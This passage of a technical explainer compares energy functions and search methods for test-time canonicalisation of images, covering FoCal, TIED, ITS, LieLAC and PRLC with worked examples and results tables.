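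Here $\epsilon$ is the noise, a list of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The noisy picture at noise level $t$ is $x_t$, and $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$ is the network's prediction of the noise in it. $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the original picture remains, and falls from near 1, when the picture is almost clean, towards 0, when it is almost all noise. The double bars with the small 2 mean the sum of the squared differences, $\mathbb{E}_\epsilon$ is an average over many draws of noise, and $T$ is the number of noise levels. Singhal and colleagues found that five to ten levels are usually enough.

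Predicting the noise amounts to guessing the clean picture, because the noisy picture is a known mixture of the two. If $\hat{x}$ is the clean picture that the prediction implies, then

$$\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big\|^2 = \frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\big\|x - \hat{x}\big\|^2$$

Many clean pictures could have produced the same noisy one. The guess with the smallest average error is their mean, weighted by how probable each is. This mean tends to lie close to the true picture if that picture is ordinary, so the error is small. If the true picture is rare, more ordinary pictures pull the mean away from it and the error grows.

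A simple case shows the connection to likelihood exactly. Suppose that pictures consist of $n$ pixels that vary independently around mid-grey, following a bell curve with variance 1. The best possible prediction of the noise is then $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,x_t$, and its average squared error is

$$n\bar\alpha_t^2 + \bar\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)\,\|x\|^2$$

where $\|x\|^2$ is the sum of the squared differences from mid-grey. The negative log-probability of the picture is $\|x\|^2/2$ plus a constant. Both quantities depend on the picture only through $\|x\|^2$ and rise with it, so the noise error ranks all pictures in exactly the order of their likelihood.

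For photographs, the connection between noise errors and likelihood is looser. A weighted sum of the errors over all noise levels gives an upper bound on an image's negative log-likelihood under the diffusion model. FoCal samples only a few levels and weights them equally. The bound may also be tighter for some images than for others, so ranking images by error could give a different order from ranking them by likelihood. Singhal and colleagues cite Graikos and colleagues (2022) for using such errors to measure how natural an image is, but do not check the ranking against measured likelihoods.

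The choice of noise levels also affects what the energy measures. For segmentation, FoCal used levels 50 to 150, where the noise hides fine detail but leaves most of the picture visible. For viewpoint changes, it used levels 500 to 1,000, where at most the broad layout can still guide the prediction. Odd textures should therefore affect the energy more for segmentation, and odd overall shapes more for viewpoint changes.

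### What each term contributes

FoCal adds the two energies with weights $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$:

$$E_{\text{FoCal}}(x) = \gamma_1 E_{\text{CLIP}}(x) + \gamma_2 E_{\text{diff}}(x)$$

Suppose an image of a dog has a CLIP energy of 0.030 upright and 0.028 upside down. CLIP alone would narrowly choose the upside-down image. If the diffusion energies are 0.110 and 0.125, the weights FoCal used for segmentation, 0.54 for CLIP and 0.67 for diffusion, give totals of 0.090 and 0.099. The upright image is chosen because its total is lower, as the two images differ more in diffusion energy than in CLIP energy.

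Singhal and colleagues tested the combination by recording how often each version of the energy picked the correct rotation:

| Energy | Pose accuracy | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP only | 68.9% | 37.1° |
| Diffusion only | 82.7% | 22.6° |
| Both | 89.5% | 13.5° |

Adding CLIP to diffusion cut the share of wrong choices from 17.3% to 10.5%. CLIP is a much weaker scorer than diffusion, so the two must fail on partly different images. In all three rows, dividing the mean error by the share of wrong choices gives an average of about 120 to 130 degrees per mistake. Most mistakes were therefore well beyond the 45 degrees between neighbouring positions on an eight-step grid.

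The comparison is limited because Singhal and colleagues do not name the dataset, and because pose accuracy is only a proxy for what a downstream classifier needs, a consistent view that it can recognise. More important, they left out the diffusion term in most of FoCal's classification tests to save computation, including those on ImageNet and on CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and STL10, three collections of small labelled photographs. The results on these datasets therefore come from the term that did worst in the comparison.

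| Test | CLIP term | Diffusion term |
|---|---|---|
| Classification on CIFAR10, CIFAR100, STL10 and ImageNet | α = 1, β = 0.5 | none |
| Segmentation of rotated photographs with SAM | weight 0.54, β = 0.2 | weight 0.67, levels 50–150 |
| Change of viewpoint | α = 1, β = 0.5, adjusted for plain backgrounds | weight 5, levels 500–1,000 |
| Day and night | single class "street" | none |
| Moving a camera through a virtual scene | ImageNet classes, β = 0.33 for the published pictures | none |
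| Colour correction | default values | weight −10, level 50 only |

The viewpoint test shows objects without their surroundings, so Singhal and colleagues had to adjust CLIP's scores for plain backgrounds. They normalised the scores with the phrase "a photo of an object on a bright white backdrop" and set the temperature, which controls how strongly differences between scores count, to 0.5.

Singhal and colleagues tuned the weights with labelled images. They recorded the models' outputs on a small training or validation set and ran 300 steps of an automatic search for the weights that gave the highest accuracy. FoCal is training-free in the sense that no network changes, but repeating this tuning on a new kind of image requires some labelled examples. This is light work compared with training PRLC. They also report that a wide range of $\beta$ works well, and they reused the values of $\alpha$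 and $\beta$ from rotation for viewpoint. A true negative log-probability would have no weights to tune. The tuned weights make the energy good at finding views that a classifier gets right, which is a different goal from estimating probability accurately but a more useful one here.

### Likelihood, typicality and plain grey pictures

CLIP's training gives a further reason not to read its score as the probability of an image. In a batch of N pairs, every picture appears in one true pair and N − 1 false ones, however common or rare such pictures are. The ideal score for telling true pairs from false ones is, apart from its scale and a constant,

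$$s(x, y) = \log \frac{p(x, y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}$$

where $y$ is the caption. How common the picture is cancels out. What remains is how much more probable the caption becomes once the picture is known.

An upright dog probably matches the word "dog" better than a sideways one because CLIP's training images included more upright dogs, so CLIP recognises them better. If so, the CLIP energy measures how well CLIP recognises each pose, which happens to correlate with how common the pose is. A CLIP model that recognised dogs equally well at every angle would give all four quarter-turns nearly the same energy. FoCal would then choose among them almost at random, but the choice would hardly matter if the same CLIP model were also the downstream model.

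A diffusion model comes closer to estimating how probable an image is, but the most probable image need not be typical. Suppose a picture in the simple case above has 10,000 pixels. The sum of squared differences from mid-grey is then close to 10,000 for practically every picture, with a standard deviation of about 141. The single most probable picture is uniformly grey, with a sum of zero, but nobody would ever see it because noisy-looking pictures, though individually less probable, are vastly more numerous. A strict test of typicality would check whether a picture's energy is close to the usual value, whereas FoCal searches for the lowest energy it can find.

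This matters when a search can change the contrast. Halving the contrast of an ordinary picture in this example reduces the sum from 10,000 to 2,500 and the energy from 5,000 to 1,250. Halving it again reduces the energy further, so a rule that minimises energy fades every picture towards grey as far as its limits allow. The Jacobian term in Kim and colleagues' posterior corrects this. It multiplies the probability of the half-contrast version by $(1/2)^{10{,}000}$, which is equivalent to adding 6,931 to the energy, more than the 3,750 that halving removes. Doubling the contrast raises the energy by 15,000, of which the Jacobian term offsets only 6,931. The original contrast is therefore the most probable of the three, and calculus shows that it is more probable than any other contrast.

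Real photographs are much less simple, since neighbouring pixels resemble each other and a diffusion model has learned a great deal about objects. Smooth areas are still easier to separate from noise than fur or leaves, so the diffusion score may favour flat pictures. This may be related to the strangest weight in the table, −10 for diffusion in the colour-correction test. Because FoCal minimises the total, a negative weight rewards candidates whose noise the network predicts badly, the opposite of what the theory recommends. The minus sign could be a misprint or reflect a different convention in the code. If it is correct, the diffusion energy at that single, low noise level was possibly misleading about colour, and tuning reversed its sign to compensate.

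Quarter-turns avoid most of this problem because they keep every pixel value, so all four candidates have the same contrast and detail. Diagonal turns require interpolation, which softens the picture slightly, and an energy that favours smoothness could rate the softened version as more typical. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* describes a similar risk, that networks trained as energies can learn to detect traces of resampling instead of the pose. To prevent this, it also applies tiny rotations, shifts and changes of scale to the untransformed training images, and randomly blurs or sharpens both the transformed and untransformed images.

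### Confidence scores from the classifier itself

FoCal's two models are large, and the downstream classifier can provide an energy with less computation. Schmidt and Stober use the classifier in their method, Inverse Transformation Search (ITS), and compared three ways of turning its outputs into a confidence score. One was the log-sum-exp energy with its sign reversed. Another used Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times with some connections randomly switched off, and treated the uncertainty of the averaged prediction as a lack of confidence.

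Both scores had the false peaks that made Schmidt and Stober distrust raw confidence. Schmidt and Stober attribute the peak at 90 degrees to how clothes are aligned in FashionMNIST, because the rotated images strongly activate the network's horizontal-edge detectors. The scores also peaked for images shrunk almost to nothing, so the plain grey picture in the invented example is a practical concern too, at least for small classifiers.

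Their third score, the curvature, measures how sharply confidence peaks. If $c_k$ is the averaged and smoothed energy, with its sign reversed, at the $k$-th of a series of evenly spaced rotations, the score is proportional to

$$2c_k - c_{k-1} - c_{k+1}$$

If the upright picture has a confidence of 9.0 and its neighbours on both sides have 6.0, its score is 6. A picture turned by 90 degrees might have a higher confidence of 9.5, but if its neighbours have 9.0, its score is only 1. Schmidt and Stober repeat the last value beyond the end of the search range, which lowers the scores of false peaks at the edge.

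The curvature score matched or beat the other two in their comparison. Averaging over ten dropout runs instead of one raised accuracy on transformed FashionMNIST images by about 9.5 points, and going from ten to fifty added only 1.4. The score relies on the right pose being a narrow peak. It also needs transformations that lie along a line with close neighbours on both sides, and four quarter-turns are too far apart for that.

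Kim and colleagues compare a classifier's confidence with a generative model more directly. They distorted handwritten digits with random affine transformations (combinations of rotation, scaling, shearing and shifting) and tested several search methods with the same two energies. One was the log-sum-exp energy of the digit classifier. The other came from a variational autoencoder, a generative model that compresses and reconstructs images and provides a bound on their likelihood. They trained the autoencoder on undistorted digits, with an added regularisation step.

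Without correction, the classifier scored 55.5% on the distorted digits. FoCal's search procedure raised this to 67.0% with the classifier's energy and 86.4% with the generative energy. With TIED, the sampling method of Kim and colleagues, the scores were 82.6% and 97.0%. Of the five methods, only ITS did worse with the generative energy, at 46.0% compared with 67.2%. The overall pattern agrees with FoCal's own comparison, in which diffusion alone beat CLIP alone. However, the generative model had an advantage because it was trained on exactly the kind of digits the search was meant to recover, whereas Stable Diffusion has no such specialised training for a user's images.

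### Distance to the training images

Schmidt and Stober are also among the authors of *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization*, which widens the choice of scores considerably. Researchers have developed many scores for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, usually so that a system can reject them. The paper treats each score as an energy and searches for the transformation that makes it smallest. It compares about twenty of them on four datasets:

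| Dataset | Content | Classifier | Best kind of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | small residual network | nearest neighbours |
| EMNIST | handwritten letters and digits | small residual network | nearest neighbours within the predicted class |
| TU Berlin | sketches, stored as pen strokes | recurrent network (reads strokes in order) | distance to the average of the predicted class |
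| ModelNet10 | 3D objects, stored as points | PointNet++ (a network for point clouds) | nearest neighbours, mixing two measures of distance |

The classifiers were trained only on untransformed examples. The test images and sketches were rotated by any angle, sheared, and scaled by a factor of up to 1.8 in either direction, while the 3D objects were only rotated. The search procedure was the same for all scores.

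The scores fall into four families. Some use only the logits, such as the largest softmax probability or the log-sum-exp energy. Others first clip or remove some of the network's internal activations, then compute a logit score. Prototype scores measure how far the image's internal features are from the average features of a class. Nearest-neighbour scores compare the image with individual training examples.

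To use a nearest-neighbour score, a program first runs the training images through the classifier and stores their features. For each candidate $x$ it computes the features $z(x)$, finds the $k$ closest stored examples and averages the distances:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in N_k(x)} d\big(z(x), z_i\big)$$

Here $N_k(x)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest examples, and $d$ can be the straight-line distance or the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity. With $k = 3$, an upright dog at distances of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14 from its nearest neighbours has a score of 0.12. The sideways dog, at distances of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35, has a score of 0.30, so the search picks the upright version. A variant uses only examples of the class that the classifier currently predicts. Its score can jump when a small rotation changes the predicted class, because the set of possible neighbours changes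 too.

Distance-based scores did best on all four datasets, and nearest-neighbour scores did best overall. Clipping the activations brought little improvement over plain logit scores. Distances also did better on rotated ImageNet objects pasted onto new backgrounds, where a nearest-neighbour score improved a ResNet-50 by more than 12 points while logit energy made almost no difference. This is probably because logits keep only what separates one class from another, whereas earlier features still contain information about pose. Two other results in the paper are consistent with this explanation. Separate scoring networks trained on EMNIST did worse when they used deeper layers of the classifier, and on the ImageNet objects, features that kept a coarse 3 × 3 layout of the picture did about three points better than features averaged over the whole picture.

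Logit energy also worked less well with a wide search. When the paper removed the limits on scaling and shearing for MNIST and allowed more evaluations, accuracy fell only slightly with the nearest-neighbour score but much more with logit energy. Logit energy apparently fails to rise for extreme distortions, as in the false peaks that Schmidt and Stober found.

A distance score requires access to suitable training images, or at least a representative sample. For MNIST, storing the features increased the model's memory use from about 19 to 230 megabytes. FoCal doesn't need stored features, which is useful with CLIP because few users have its 400 million training pairs. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization* did not include FoCal's energies in its comparison, so it remains unclear whether CLIP and diffusion would beat nearest neighbours on the same images. The paper suggests combining the two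 approaches.

A score that is good at detecting unusual images may not be good for correcting them. On EMNIST, the paper found that settings tuned for standard detection measures were not the best for canonicalisation. Choosing the settings that most often gave an original image a lower score than its transformed copy did not solve the problem either, because that test compares the original with only one alternative. A search tries dozens, and one strange candidate with a very low score can make it choose the wrong image. The paper therefore tuned the scores for the accuracy of the complete search, using labelled validation images with the same distortions as the test set, so its scores, like FoCal's weights, depended on labelled examples.

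## Generating candidate images and searching among them

An energy can only rank the images that a program gives it, so the choice of candidates matters as much as the score. Before FoCal can run, a user has to decide what kind of transformation to undo and over what range. For each photograph, the program then works as follows:

1. It makes a first set of candidates, such as eight rotated copies.
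2. It computes the energy of each one.
3. If the range is continuous, it uses the energies found so far to pick another setting, makes that candidate and scores it. It repeats this until it has tried a fixed number of candidates.
4. It takes the candidate with the lowest energy as the canonical view.
5. It runs the unchanged downstream model on that view and, for a segmenter, maps the mask back onto the original photograph.

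These steps do not identify which kind of transformation has affected the photograph, and Singhal and colleagues leave open how a program could choose the right kind by itself. Trying all kinds together requires much more computation, because eight rotations, 12 contrast settings and 35 colour shifts make 3,360 combinations.

### Formulas and generative models

A formula is enough to rotate a photograph or change its contrast or colour. To change colour, FoCal multiplies the red, green and blue values of every pixel by a separate constant for each colour, as if the light had changed. The strengths of red and blue relative to green determine all three constants. Generating these candidates requires only the photograph and a range for each of the two strengths. It takes almost no computation, and it cannot add anything to the scene that the camera did not record.

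Changes of viewpoint and time of day require a generative model, which needs much more information in advance. FoCal's 3D generator renders 60 views of an object and needs the object's outline, because it works on objects without their background. For day and night, Singhal and colleagues used UrbanIR, a relighting model that reconstructs a street scene from video. They used versions already trained on a collection of driving footage. They also made in-between images by blending the day and night versions in Stable Diffusion's internal compressed representation. A single night photograph of an unknown street would not be enough for this set-up.

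A generative model can also change what the picture shows. If it turns an unusual chair into an ordinary bench, the result may have low energy because it looks typical. The energy is computed from the candidate alone, so it cannot show that the object has changed.

### Choosing the next candidate

Scoring every candidate is practical for eight rotations but becomes impractical as the number of parameters grows. Ten settings per parameter give 10 candidates for contrast (one parameter), 100 for colour (two) and a million for the position and direction of a camera (six). For such cases FoCal uses Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for finding the minimum of a function that is slow to evaluate. It fits a statistical model to the energies measured so far and uses the model to choose the next setting to try.

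The statistical model is a Gaussian process. For every untried setting, it gives a normal distribution of possible energies, whose mean is the best guess and whose standard deviation measures the uncertainty. A function called the kernel determines how much the energy at one setting reveals about the energy at another. FoCal uses the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

$$k(a,b) = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\|a-b\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

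Here $a$ and $b$ are two settings, $s$ is the standard deviation before any measurements, and the length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the connection fades with distance. If $m$ is the energy expected beforehand, the mean and variance at a new setting $t$ are

$$\mu(t) = m + k_t^\top K^{-1}(e - m), \qquad \sigma^2(t) = s^2 - k_t^\top K^{-1}k_t$$

where $e$ lists the measured energies, $K$ holds the kernel values between all pairs of settings already tried, and $k_t$ holds those between $t$ and each of them.

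Suppose the predicted energy is 0.60 everywhere, with a standard deviation of 0.20, and the program then measures 0.50 at one contrast setting. One length scale away, the mean falls to 0.54 and the standard deviation to 0.16. Two length scales away, the mean is 0.59 and the standard deviation is 0.198, so the measurement barely changes the prediction there.

The program then has to choose between settings that look good and settings it knows little about. It picks the one with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which the new energy would beat the best so far, counting any failure to beat it as zero:

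$$\text{EI}(t) = (E_{\text{best}} - \mu)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{E_{\text{best}} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the bell curve at $z$. Suppose the best energy so far is 0.50. Candidate A has a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.02, so $z = 2.5$ and

$$\text{EI}_A = 0.05 \times 0.994 + 0.02 \times 0.018 \approx 0.050$$

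Candidate B has a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.20, so $z = -0.25$ and

$$\text{EI}_B = -0.05 \times 0.401 + 0.20 \times 0.387 \approx 0.057$$

The program tries B because B's energy might be far lower, even though B has only a 40% chance of bringing any improvement and A would almost certainly bring a small one. If B's standard deviation were 0.15, its expected improvement would be only 0.038 and the program would try A.

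Singhal and colleagues say that Bayesian optimisation typically finds good solutions in 50 to 100 evaluations, but their main lighting experiments use fewer. The contrast search starts with three evenly spaced settings and four random ones, and uses expected improvement to choose only the last five. The colour search uses a 3 × 3 grid, six random settings and 20 chosen by the optimiser. The camera search in a virtual scene uses 150 positions chosen by the optimiser, sometimes after 450 random ones. They do not compare these searches with purely random ones of the same length, so it is unclear how much the statistical model helps, especially for contrast.

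### Trees, random samples and slopes

The RBF kernel assumes that the energy varies smoothly, but energies from neural networks often don't. Kim and colleagues plotted a digit classifier's energy against the digit's rotation angle and found a curve with many small dips.

ITS, the tree search of Schmidt and Stober, might try ten rotations at the first level and keep the best three. It then tries ten shears for each of these, and ten scalings for the best result in each branch. This takes 70 evaluations instead of the 1,000 needed to try every combination. But ITS must choose the rotations while the shear and scale are still wrong, so the order of the levels matters. Coordinate descent also adjusts one parameter at a time, but it follows only the best option and may go through the parameters more than once.

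Random search samples all the parameters at once and keeps the best samples. Local refinement then improves these with a few steps of gradient descent, which follows the slope of the energy downhill. Gradient descent can also run on its own from several random starting points, though each run may end in the nearest local minimum. Both uses of gradient descent require an energy whose slope the program can compute, and each step takes about twice as much compute as evaluating the energy alone. Simulated annealing moves at random and sometimes accepts a worse image, which helps it leave a local minimum. It accepts worse images less often as the search goes on.

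In *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, Lindner and colleagues gave each of these methods 60 evaluations per input. They averaged the results over three energies: the classifier's logit energy, a nearest-neighbour distance within the predicted class, and a network trained to predict whether the classifier would be right. The first number in each cell below is the accuracy on transformed inputs. The number in brackets is the final energy, scaled so that 0 is the lowest that any of the searches found and 1 is the highest.

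| Search | MNIST digits | EMNIST letters and digits | ModelNet10 3D objects | TU Berlin sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, with local refinement | 88.0% (0.27) | 59.9% (0.36) | 41.9% (0.44) | not tested |
| Random | 87.0% (0.46) | 57.4% (0.56) | 40.3% (0.53) | 21.1% (0.47) |
| Gradient descent, several starts | 85.6% (0.42) | 54.0% (0.57) | 39.6% (0.55) | not tested |
| Simulated annealing | 85.0% (0.47) | 56.3% (0.56) | 40.2% (0.54) | 21.3% (0.47) |
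| ITS | 83.6% (0.34) | 55.7% (0.44) | 39.2% (0.59) | 25.3% (0.34) |
| Coordinate descent, extra samples for the first parameter, evenly spaced | 83.0% (0.22) | 57.0% (0.30) | 40.2% (0.48) | 28.7% (0.69) |
| The same, randomly spaced | 82.6% (0.24) | 56.0% (0.32) | 38.4% (0.52) | 26.1% (0.36) |
| Coordinate descent | 80.2% (0.33) | 52.2% (0.42) | 37.5% (0.52) | 24.4% (0.37) |
| Coordinate descent, one pass | 80.1% (0.33) | 52.2% (0.42) | 36.0% (0.59) | 24.5% (0.37) |

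The published table has the MNIST and EMNIST results the other way round, which is almost certainly a labelling error. As printed, MNIST's ten digits would be much harder to classify than EMNIST's larger set of letters and digits, but the paper's main results give 89.8% for transformed MNIST and 56.1% for transformed EMNIST.

Random search with local refinement was the most accurate method wherever Lindner and colleagues tried it. On EMNIST it led with budgets above about 30 evaluations, but coordinate descent could do better with fewer. On sketches, ITS and coordinate descent beat random search even with large budgets. Running time gives little reason to prefer one method over another. On an NVIDIA RTX 5080, a batch of 128 digits took 0.11 seconds with random search, 0.12 with local refinement added, 0.14 with ITS and 0.18 with simulated annealing. Lindner and colleagues left Bayesian optimisation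 out of the accuracy comparison and suggest it for future work.

### When a lower energy gives a worse answer

The searches that came closest to the minimum were often not the most accurate. On MNIST, evenly spaced coordinate descent ended about twice as close to the minimum as random search, but its accuracy was four points lower. On the sketches, the same method was the most accurate even though it ended furthest from the minimum. The search that came closest was also the most accurate only on the 3D objects.

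Since finding a lower energy can reduce accuracy, some of the lowest energies must belong to images that the classifier gets wrong. Lindner and colleagues mapped several scores for one EMNIST character as they varied its rotation and shear. Mostly the same images were rated badly by all the scores, but the minima were at quite different combinations of rotation and shear. Scattered samples can easily hit a correct image in a broad energy valley, while a search over one parameter at a time may be more likely to find a narrow dip around a strange image. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since the distances in the table are averages over many images and three different energies.

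The energy is still useful for guiding the search. Lindner and colleagues added local refinement to random search on three datasets, which brought the results closer to the energy minimum and raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.5 points.

Narrowing the search range can also help. In another test on MNIST, with logit energy and random search, accuracy was higher with a range that allowed less scaling and shearing than with one that contained the exact inverse of every distortion. The narrower range probably excluded some false minima, although it also spaced the same 60 samples more closely.

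### Diffusion over transformations

TIED, the method of Kim and colleagues, uses far more evaluations to deal with rugged energies. It starts with a random transformation and gradually turns it into a probable one, much as an image generator such as Stable Diffusion gradually turns noise into a picture. TIED only applies transformations from the chosen group to the input image, so it cannot invent new content.

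Let $g$ be the current guess at the distortion and $E(g)$ the energy of the picture after undoing it. At each step, the program draws $N$ random transformations $w_i$, combines each with $g$, and computes

$$f(g) = \log \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-E(g w_i^{-1}) - \log \lambda(w_i)}$$

where $\lambda$ corrects for the way that inverting a transformation can change volumes in the group. It then updates the guess:

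$$g \leftarrow g\,\exp\!\big(\gamma^2\,\nabla f(g)\,\Delta t + \gamma z\big)$$

$\nabla f$ is the slope of $f$, $\Delta t$ is the step size, $z$ is random noise and $\gamma$ is the noise level. The function $\exp$ turns a small change in the parameters into a member of the group.

The slope of $f$ is a weighted average of the slopes at the $N$ sampled points, with more weight on points with lower energy. If $\lambda$ is 1 and two points have energies of 1 and 4, their weights are 95% and 5%. The noise level is high at first, so the samples cover a wide area and the guess moves towards a broad valley without getting stuck in small dips. As the noise level falls, the samples draw closer together and the guess settles on a precise answer.

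For images, Kim and colleagues use 50 steps. They run the process 64 times for each image and keep the result with the lowest energy. This requires 6,400 evaluations with two samples per step, or 12,800 with four. To save time, they also leave out the Jacobian term of their posterior, which they say has a negligible effect on performance.

Kim and colleagues first tested TIED on an artificial energy with two equally low minima, defined on the group of ten-dimensional rotations, which has 45 parameters. TIED found both minima in 100 steps. For comparison, they ran a Langevin sampler, which follows the slope of the energy while adding random noise, for 100,000 steps. Each TIED step used 100 samples, so TIED needed about a tenth as many evaluations as the Langevin sampler, a smaller difference than the step counts suggest.

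**Distorted digits.** The second test is the one that compared a classifier's energy with a generative one on affine distortions of MNIST digits. It also covered perspective distortions, like those of a page photographed at an angle. Each set had 10,000 digits, and the classifier scored 99.4% on undistorted digits. Every search used the same two energies, so the FoCal row shows results for its Bayesian search without CLIP or Stable Diffusion. LieLAC, the method from *Lie Algebra Canonicalization*, follows the slope from 64 starting points in this test.

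| Search | Affine, classifier energy | Affine, generative energy | Perspective, classifier energy | Perspective, generative energy | Time for affine test (classifier / generative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 55.5% | 88.0% | 88.0% | – |
| ITS | 67.2% | 46.0% | – | – | 12 / 13 min |
| FoCal's search | 67.0% | 86.4% | 86.5% | 89.7% | 7 / 7 h |
| Langevin | 54.0% | 74.7% | 88.3% | 93.8% | 65 / 90 min |
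| LieLAC | 73.8% | 94.4% | 85.9% | 97.4% | 30 / 75 min |
| TIED | 82.6% | 97.0% | 89.8% | 97.4% | 37 / 50 min |

TIED had the highest accuracy in every column, although LieLAC almost matched it on perspective distortions with the generative energy. With that energy, TIED also beat two equivariant networks built for these distortions, which scored 95.1% and 95.7% after 36 hours of training each. With the classifier's energy, TIED did not beat those networks, and FoCal's search and LieLAC were slightly less accurate on perspective distortions than no correction.

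More computation did little to make up for the weaker energy. On affine distortions with the classifier's energy, TIED scored 75.5% with ten steps and one sample per step. Using 100 steps and ten samples per step, which takes a hundred times the computation, raised this to 83.8%, still 13 points below the accuracy with the generative energy. The classifier's energy also produced corrected digits that were less like the training digits. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) between the two sets, which is lower when they are more alike, was 5.05 with the classifier's energy and 0.71 with the generative one.

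Extra steps improved accuracy more than extra samples did. For the same number of evaluations, a hundred steps with one sample each gave 82.9% accuracy, while ten steps with ten samples each gave 78.4%. Keeping the noise level constant, whether high or low, instead of letting it fall reduced accuracy to about 60%.

**Physical equations.** The third test used no images. DeepONet, a network that predicts how a quantity such as heat changes over time, received inputs that symmetries of the equation had moved outside its training range. The energy was the distance to that range. These were the prediction errors:

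| Search | Heat equation | Heat equation, network trained with augmentation | Burgers' equation (a simple model of fluid flow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs within the training range | 0.011 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Transformed inputs, no search | 0.690 | 0.081 | 0.867 |
| FoCal's search | 1.948 | 1.000 | 0.202 |
| Langevin | 0.565 | 0.247 | 0.739 |
| LieLAC | 0.066 | 0.078 | 0.187 |
| TIED | 0.043 | 0.052 | 0.178 |

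TIED took 20 to 30 seconds, LieLAC 17 to 20 seconds, FoCal's search 7.5 to 17 minutes and the Langevin sampler at least an hour. Bayesian optimisation worked well on Burgers' equation but made results worse on the heat equation. Kim and colleagues suspect this is partly because some of the symmetries of Burgers' equation behave like ordinary flat coordinates, which suit Bayesian optimisation better.

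These tests make a good case for TIED as a search method, but Kim and colleagues did not try it on photographs or with FoCal's own energies. Thousands of evaluations are practical with a small digit classifier, but each one would take far more compute with Stable Diffusion.

### Computing cost and running time

Singhal and colleagues give the cost of FoCal as

$$N \times (C_{\text{transform}} + C_{\text{energy}} + C_{\text{inference}})$$

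where $N$ is the number of candidates and the three costs are for making a candidate, scoring it and running the downstream model. Test-time augmentation costs $N \times C_{\text{inference}}$. The formula overstates FoCal's cost, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, because the downstream model has to run only on the winner.

Their worked example uses eight rotations, five diffusion steps per candidate and CLIP as the classifier. Each candidate needs one CLIP pass and five diffusion passes, and rotating the image adds almost no compute, so the total is eight times the compute for one candidate. They estimate this at about 56 times the compute needed to classify the image once with CLIP. Test-time augmentation over the same rotations would take eight times the compute of a single CLIP pass.

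Most of FoCal's classification tests left out the diffusion model, which makes the measured costs look lower:

| Task | Candidates | Diffusion steps per candidate | Operations, relative to one CLIP pass | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, classification | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.47 s |
| Rotation, segmentation | 4 | 10 | 58 | 0.94 s |
| Contrast | 12 | 0 | 12 | 1.22 s |
| Colour | 35 | 0 | 35 | 5.2 s |
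| Colour correction | 60 | 1 | 140 | 10.3 s |
| 3D viewpoint | 61 | 5 | not measured | 13.3 s |

The code was not optimised. Singhal and colleagues ran the 3D test on an NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada and everything else on an RTX 2080 Ti, an older consumer card, so the 3D time is not directly comparable with the others. Building the 3D object took about 6 seconds, or 45% of the 3D time. Searching for a camera position in the virtual scene took 238 seconds.

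Each candidate required the same amount of computation in the rotation, contrast and colour tests, but took about 0.06 seconds for rotation, 0.10 for contrast and 0.15 for colour. Bayesian optimisation probably causes the difference, because it has to update its statistical model and choose the next setting before the graphics card can continue.

Processing candidates in parallel can save much of the waiting time when they are all known in advance. With enough hardware, a program can score eight rotations and run all the diffusion steps at the same time, because each step adds noise to the original candidate instead of building on the previous step. Singhal and colleagues estimate that the delay could then fall to that of the slowest single pass through CLIP, the diffusion model or the classifier. This assumes that the classifier runs on every candidate before one is chosen. If it runs only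 on the chosen candidate, its running time adds to the delay.

Bayesian optimisation benefits less from running candidates in parallel. In the colour search, the 15 starting candidates can run together, but the next 20 have to run one after another, which makes at least 21 rounds. The contrast search needs at least six rounds. Random search needs only one, plus a few more for local refinement. TIED needs 50 rounds, but each can handle all 64 runs at once, which helps to explain why it finished the affine test in under an hour while FoCal's search took seven hours. Running candidates in parallel doesn't reduce the number of operations or the electricity they use. Testing fewer candidates, using a smaller scoring model or skipping images that need no correction would reduce both.

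## Rotation in the image plane

There are only eight candidate rotations, so a program can score them all and always find the one with the lowest energy. If it still picks a bad view, the fault is in the energy rather than the search, which makes rotation the clearest test of FoCal's scores. Researchers had also trained canonicalisers for rotation before FoCal, so it can be compared with them.

### How a trained canonicaliser picks the rotation

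Mondal, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models*, put a small equivariant network in front of an existing classifier or segmenter. Their method is PRLC, short for prior-regularised learned canonicalisation. With eight rotations, it works as follows:

1. The small network applies each of its filters in eight orientations, 45 degrees apart, and averages the responses over the whole picture. This leaves one number per rotation.
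2. A softmax turns the eight numbers into probabilities.
3. The program undoes the most probable rotation and gives the result to the downstream model.

Suppose the network gives an upright dog an 80% probability of being "not turned". If the dog is turned by 90 degrees, the same eight probabilities move two places along the list, so "turned by 90 degrees" gets the 80%. The architecture guarantees this shift, apart from small interpolation errors at the diagonal angles, so the network can learn to straighten sideways dogs without training on any.

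Equivariance alone doesn't determine which pose counts as unrotated. Kaba and colleagues let the classifier's training loss determine this, which works if the canonicaliser and the classifier learn together from scratch. It worked badly with a classifier already trained on upright photographs. On CIFAR10, Mondal and colleagues found that the canonical views of the test images still had all orientations after training.

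Their remedy is the prior, an extra loss that treats every training photograph as if it were already in the right pose:

$$L_{\text{prior}} = -\log p(\text{no turn} \mid x)$$

A probability of 80% for "no turn" gives a loss of 0.22, and a probability of 10% gives 2.30. Minimising the average loss over the training images moves the canonical views towards the poses those images already had. For classification, Mondal and colleagues added 100 times this loss to the usual one and trained both networks together. Training through SAM would have taken too much compute, so in that case they trained only the canonicaliser, using this prior loss alone.

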